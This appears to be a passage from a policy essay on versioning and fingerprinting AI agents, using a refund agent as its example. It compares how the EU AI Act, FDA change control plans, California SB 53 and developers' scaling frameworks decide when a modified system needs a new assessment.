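*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to catch an operator who earns a good reputation and then secretly swaps the model. The system combines hashes of the model, fine-tune and settings with a behavioral fingerprint made up of recent measurements such as response time, refusal rate and benchmark score. A mismatch between the two raises a warning. In one example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, though Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that a busy server could be the cause. A substitute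 model that was just as fast and refused just as often might pass, so a shop whose agent handles refunds would need to add the agent's refund error rate to the fingerprint.

The strictest approach ties an agent's identity to its model. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that puts a hash of the model's parameters and software version into the agent's identity document, so any modification invalidates the identity. An agent therefore can't keep its reputation after its model is swapped, but a good agent also loses its history after a harmless update, and a bad agent can use an update to escape its record.

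### Pairing a fingerprint with a version number

A hash changes too often to be the only identifier. If every corrected typo started a new record, few versions would handle enough cases to give a useful success rate. A permanent name isn't enough either, because it can stay the same after the operator replaces the model.

An identifier with two parts avoids both problems. The first is a fingerprint, which changes automatically when any recorded component of the agent changes. The second is a version number, which someone raises only when tests show a change in behavior or when nobody has ruled one out. The shop might call its agent "refund-agent 4.0.0, fingerprint 7c1e". Results are stored by fingerprint, and fingerprints with the same version number can share a record.

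*Anumati* uses part of this design for consent. It keeps a stable agent ID beside a hash of the model's name, tools, prompt and settings. When the hash changes, the system re-evaluates what the agent had agreed to. Each consent can also be set to lapse when the service changes, when the agent changes, or when either does. The shop could set similar rules for its claims, with safety claims lapsing at any new fingerprint and accuracy claims only at a new major version.

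The numbering follows a convention from ordinary software, MAJOR.MINOR.PATCH, which *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) describes. A higher major number means that programs written for the old interface may stop working. But an update can make an agent dangerous without breaking any of those programs. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined changes to tool servers that kept every old call valid but could widen an agent's authority, and confirmed at least 76 of them in 20 of 228 pairs of successive releases. For example, if the refund tool gained an optional field for the recipient's bank account, all old refund calls would still work, but the agent could now send money to a stranger.

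*ECM Contracts* (2026), a proposal for robot software, instead bases the version number on what users rely on. A patch changes no guarantees, a minor release adds abilities without weakening any guarantee, and a major release may invalidate earlier approvals. An update that needs a new permission can be major even if its inputs and outputs look the same. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) adds a behavioral test that compares success rates, timing, anomalies and recovery from errors. A new version can fail this test even if it succeeds more often on average. That would be the right result for a refund agent that made fewer small errors but more double payments.

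For the refund agent, the rules could work like this:

| Change | Fingerprint | Version | What happens to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected typo that passes a quick check | New | 4.0.1 | Continues |
| New ability to refund gift cards, with old cases inside the 2-point margin | New | 4.1.0 | Continues for old cases and starts empty for gift cards |
| New model that also stays inside the margin and passes the safety tests | New | 4.2.0 | Old results remain as history, and the new tests support the current claims |
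| New model that fails or hasn't been tested | New | 5.0.0 | Starts again |
| Provider quietly lowers the model's precision | Same | Same | Continues, perhaps wrongly |

The shop should compare each version with 4.0.0, the version the agent's reliability record is based on, and publish the tests behind each version number. "Version 4.2.0" might mean that accuracy on refunds stayed within 2 points of 4.0.0's, but a buyer can't use it to judge an ability that nobody tested.

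### Who decides when to raise the number

The operator can misuse the version number by keeping it at 4 to preserve a good record or raising it to 5 to get rid of a bad one. The loss of reputation that *Tempting the Agent* describes does little to deter an operator whose score is already terrible. A registry should therefore link each version to its predecessor and keep earlier failures visible. It could use the method of AuditableLLM, a system that Otsuka and colleagues describe for recording changes to models. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would break the chain.

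If a shop uses an agent only for its own refunds, it can choose the version number itself, since it pays for the mistakes. If it sells the agent to other shops, an outside evaluator should choose the number, using test cases the seller hasn't seen. A buyer may still need its own tests, because an update that doesn't change how the agent handles refunds for lamps might change how it handles refunds for airline tickets. Some laws require a new assessment after certain changes, whatever the version number.

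The model provider is poorly placed to choose the number because it doesn't know each customer's tasks or tolerance for mistakes. But only the provider can report changes to its weights, filters and serving stack. Without those reports, the case in the last row of the table will keep occurring, and neither the shop nor an evaluator will know when to run the tests.

The shop can partly protect itself by running 100 fixed cases every week, even when the fingerprint hasn't changed. This costs $20 a week at 20 cents a case, if software can grade the answers. Suppose the shop investigates whenever the agent makes eight or more mistakes. An agent with a steady 3% error rate would trigger a false alarm in about 1% of weeks if its mistakes were random, while one whose error rate had risen to 10% would trigger an alarm in about 79% of weeks. If a larger test confirms that the error rate has risen,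 the shop should date a new major version from the last normal weekly result, since the fault could have begun at any time after it.

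## Laws and certificates that define a significant change

In some fields, the law determines when a changed AI system needs a new assessment, even though a company can choose its own agent's version numbers. Most of these laws don't apply to the refund agent because they don't cover refunds, but they would matter to the shop if it used a similar agent to screen job applicants.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

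The EU's AI Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains when a change requires a new assessment. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then legally counts as a new system. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

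Under the Commission's guide to EU product rules, a company doing the new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the modification leaves unaffected. This resembles Cho and Gupta's rule for carrying results across a change. Both rules have the same weakness, which is that someone has to know what the change affects.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release don't count as substantial modifications if the provider described them in the original assessment and the technical documentation. A provider can therefore save work later by assessing a wide range of possible updates at the start.

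Schnurr shows how hard the definition is to apply with a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs.

| Change to the hiring system | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to judge staff for promotion, with new data and video analysis | Likely, if unplanned |
| The retailer uses it for every job it advertises | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications | Unclear, though accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
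| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off | Unclear, though the risks may shift |
| The vendor replaces the underlying model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the original assessment covered it |

The change in the last row damages a reliability record the most, but a provider that planned for it well enough may not need a new assessment.

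An exempt change can also harm another system. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system rates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model under a plan declared in advance, making the ratings more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then work less well because its vendor validated it with the old ratings. The refund agent has the same problem when a supplier changes what a number means.

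Providers are still waiting for official guidance on these cases. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, from the European Office of Cyprus, lists guidelines on substantial modification among those the Commission plans to issue. Schnurr described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox says that separate draft guidelines on high-risk classification cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. Splitting a hiring decision among several agents may therefore not avoid the rules.

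An amendment to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also moved the deadlines for the high-risk requirements, which now apply from December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

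### One third of the original compute

The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind an agent. Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training.

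Few fine-tunes come close to that threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, and a company fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens in total. If each token takes about as much computing power as in the original training, the fine-tune uses 0.00003% of the original total. The company could use a million times as much and still be just under the threshold. But Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples of insecure code to make GPT-4o give misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

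### Changes approved in advance by the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. The maker of a medical device normally needs new authorization for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI device can submit a plan for future changes along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without new authorization.

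A plan has three parts. The first describes each modification. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will develop and test each modification and what results it must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks.

The FDA (2024) authorized one such plan for SleepStageML, software from Beacon Biosignals that labels each 30-second stretch of an overnight brain activity recording as wakefulness or one of four sleep stages. A clinician reviews the labels. In a test on 100 patients, the software matched the experts' majority label on 84% of the stretches that had one. The plan allows Beacon to change four parts of the software.

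| Part | What Beacon can change |
|---|---|
| Neural network | Training data, training settings, and the architecture within limits on size and type |
| Signal preparation | Settings for steps such as filtering |
| Final labeling | How the software turns the network's probabilities into sleep stages |
| Quality check | The thresholds for rejecting an unusable recording |

After any of these changes, Beacon must repeat all its software tests and the clinical validation. For each sleep stage, the new version must be non-inferior both to the original SleepStageML and to the older product that the FDA compared it with. It must pass on full nights, on two-hour segments, and on recordings with the minimum number of electrode channels. If Beacon changes the quality check, the share of readable recordings that the software rejects must also stay within a preset limit, because Beacon could otherwise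 raise the software's score by rejecting difficult recordings.

The plan also prevents the gradual decline that comes from comparing each version only with the previous one. Overall agreement with the experts must be non-inferior to that of the best version released so far. Suppose the permitted loss is 2 points and an update raises agreement from 84% to 88%. A later version that scored 85% would fail, even though it beat the original. Beacon must also inform its users of each new version and how well it performs.

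US law adds a similar safeguard for other companies' products. If a company seeks clearance by comparing its device with one that has a change plan, it must compare against the version the FDA authorized before any changes were made under the plan. A series of planned updates therefore can't lower the standard for the next product.

Apple's plan for the Apple Watch feature that detects irregular heart rhythms is narrower. According to the summary Apple submitted to the FDA in June 2023, reproduced by Innolitics, the company can retrain the algorithm that classifies pulse readings, but only with the same architecture and number of parameters. It can also change how many irregular readings in a row trigger a notification. The plan treats these as separate modifications, and each must leave the other's algorithm unchanged, so if a test fails, Apple knows which algorithm to examine.

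In the December 2024 version of its guidance, the FDA counts a failure to meet a preset performance criterion as a deviation from the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and a company that releases the change without submitting it risks seizure of the product or a court order.

The refund shop could write a similar plan for its prompt, harness and tools. A rented model would be harder to cover, because the shop can't promise to test a change to the serving software that its provider never announces. Beacon doesn't have this problem because it controls every part on its list.

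The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices built on generative AI. In August, it published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before release and monitoring afterward (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Letting an agent order treatment without a doctor's approval would raise its risk on that scale, but switching to a new model with the same permissions might not, even if the new model made more mistakes.

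### State laws and developers' own rules

California's SB 53 regulates the developers of the most powerful models, not the companies that build agents with them. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, but the law doesn't define how large a modification has to be. Large developers must also review their safety frameworks every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely.

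AI developers' own frameworks also define when a model must be reassessed. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, was less tied to computing power. It also covered significant changes in how OpenAI deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if those changes meant that earlier safety reports no longer applied.

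These frameworks deal with severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, so they would not require a new evaluation just because a new model tripled the refund agent's error rate.

### Certificates for agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes a certificate that comes closer to covering an agent's whole configuration. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who can only watch and stop it. An outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

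On a strict reading, the certificate would lapse when any part it covers changes. This is component identity again, and it would require a new certificate for a corrected typo. A looser reading requires a rule for which changes count. The certificate also limits how freely an agent may act, but it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds. Two refund agents could both qualify to work with staff approval even if one made three times as many mistakes.

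An expiry date, like the one on AgentDID's credentials, is simpler and eventually forces a new test even if nobody reported a change.

### Four changes under each rule

The table applies these rules to four changes that can affect a reliability record. I assume a hiring agent for the EU's high-risk rule, a medical agent for the FDA's, and no advance plan that covers the change. "If found" means the rule applies only if someone discovers, or has good reason to expect, a large enough effect on the system.

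| Rule | One-line prompt edit | New harness release | 4-bit serving | Router change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | If found | If found | If found | If found |
| EU one-third guideline | No | No | No | No |
| FDA rules for device changes | If found | If found | If found | If found |
| California SB 53 | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | No | Only with a large gain in capability | Probably not | Probably not |
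| Autonomy certificate, read strictly | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes, if it adds a model |

The EU and FDA rules could cover all four changes, but only if the provider's tests are good enough. Anthropic's first tests missed the harm from its limit on Claude Code's text length. A hiring company with equally narrow tests could have made a similar edit in good faith without a new assessment.

A 4-bit model can also pass a test of overall accuracy while making far more wrong tool calls, as one of Jang and colleagues' models did. The provider would notice only if it had set a separate limit on wrong tool calls. Without advance notice from its host, the provider might not know that the precision had changed. Schnurr points out that the AI Act has few procedures for companies to inform each other of modifications, and seems not to require a third party that modifies a system to notify the original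 provider.

Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and don't qualify, and a list of the places where risky changes occur. The suggested list includes fine-tuning, revised system prompts that unlock new abilities, agent scaffolding and replaced guardrails. It would draw attention to some prompt edits and harness releases, but I would add numerical precision and routing, which it doesn't name.

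### Why regulators accept crude measures

The clearest legal tests use computing power or intended purpose, because an inspector can check both without running the system. The developer's records show the computing power used, and the product's documents state its purpose.

The computing power used in a modification is a poor guide to its effects, as the insecure-code experiment shows. Intended purpose is more useful, because it determines which cases a system handles and how much harm a mistake can do. If a hiring agent starts choosing staff for promotion, its hiring record is weak evidence of how well it will make the new decisions. But an agent can become better or worse at the same job without a change in purpose, and none of the four changes in the table alters the agent's purpose.

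Regulators know that computing power is an imperfect measure. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission defends using it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the law's definitions each year. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

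A behavioral test meets those standards poorly. Nobody can run it until the modified system exists, and the result depends on chance and on which cases and margin the tester chooses, so two honest companies could test the same update and disagree about whether it was significant.

A stricter rule could also discourage repairs. Schnurr warns that providers might stop improving their systems if too many updates required a new assessment, and argues that routine updates should usually be exempt. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or advised the project behind the paper, and they would benefit from a narrow definition of significant change. The concern is still reasonable, because Anthropic removed the harmful line from its prompt four days after release, and a company that had to wait months for approval might have left it in place.

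Small updates can add up to a large unreviewed change, so Schnurr suggests that regulators consider periodic reassessments of their combined effect. These would add to providers' costs, but a provider could make many small fixes before paying for one assessment. Assessors would have to compare the current system with the one that passed the original assessment, not with the previous version.
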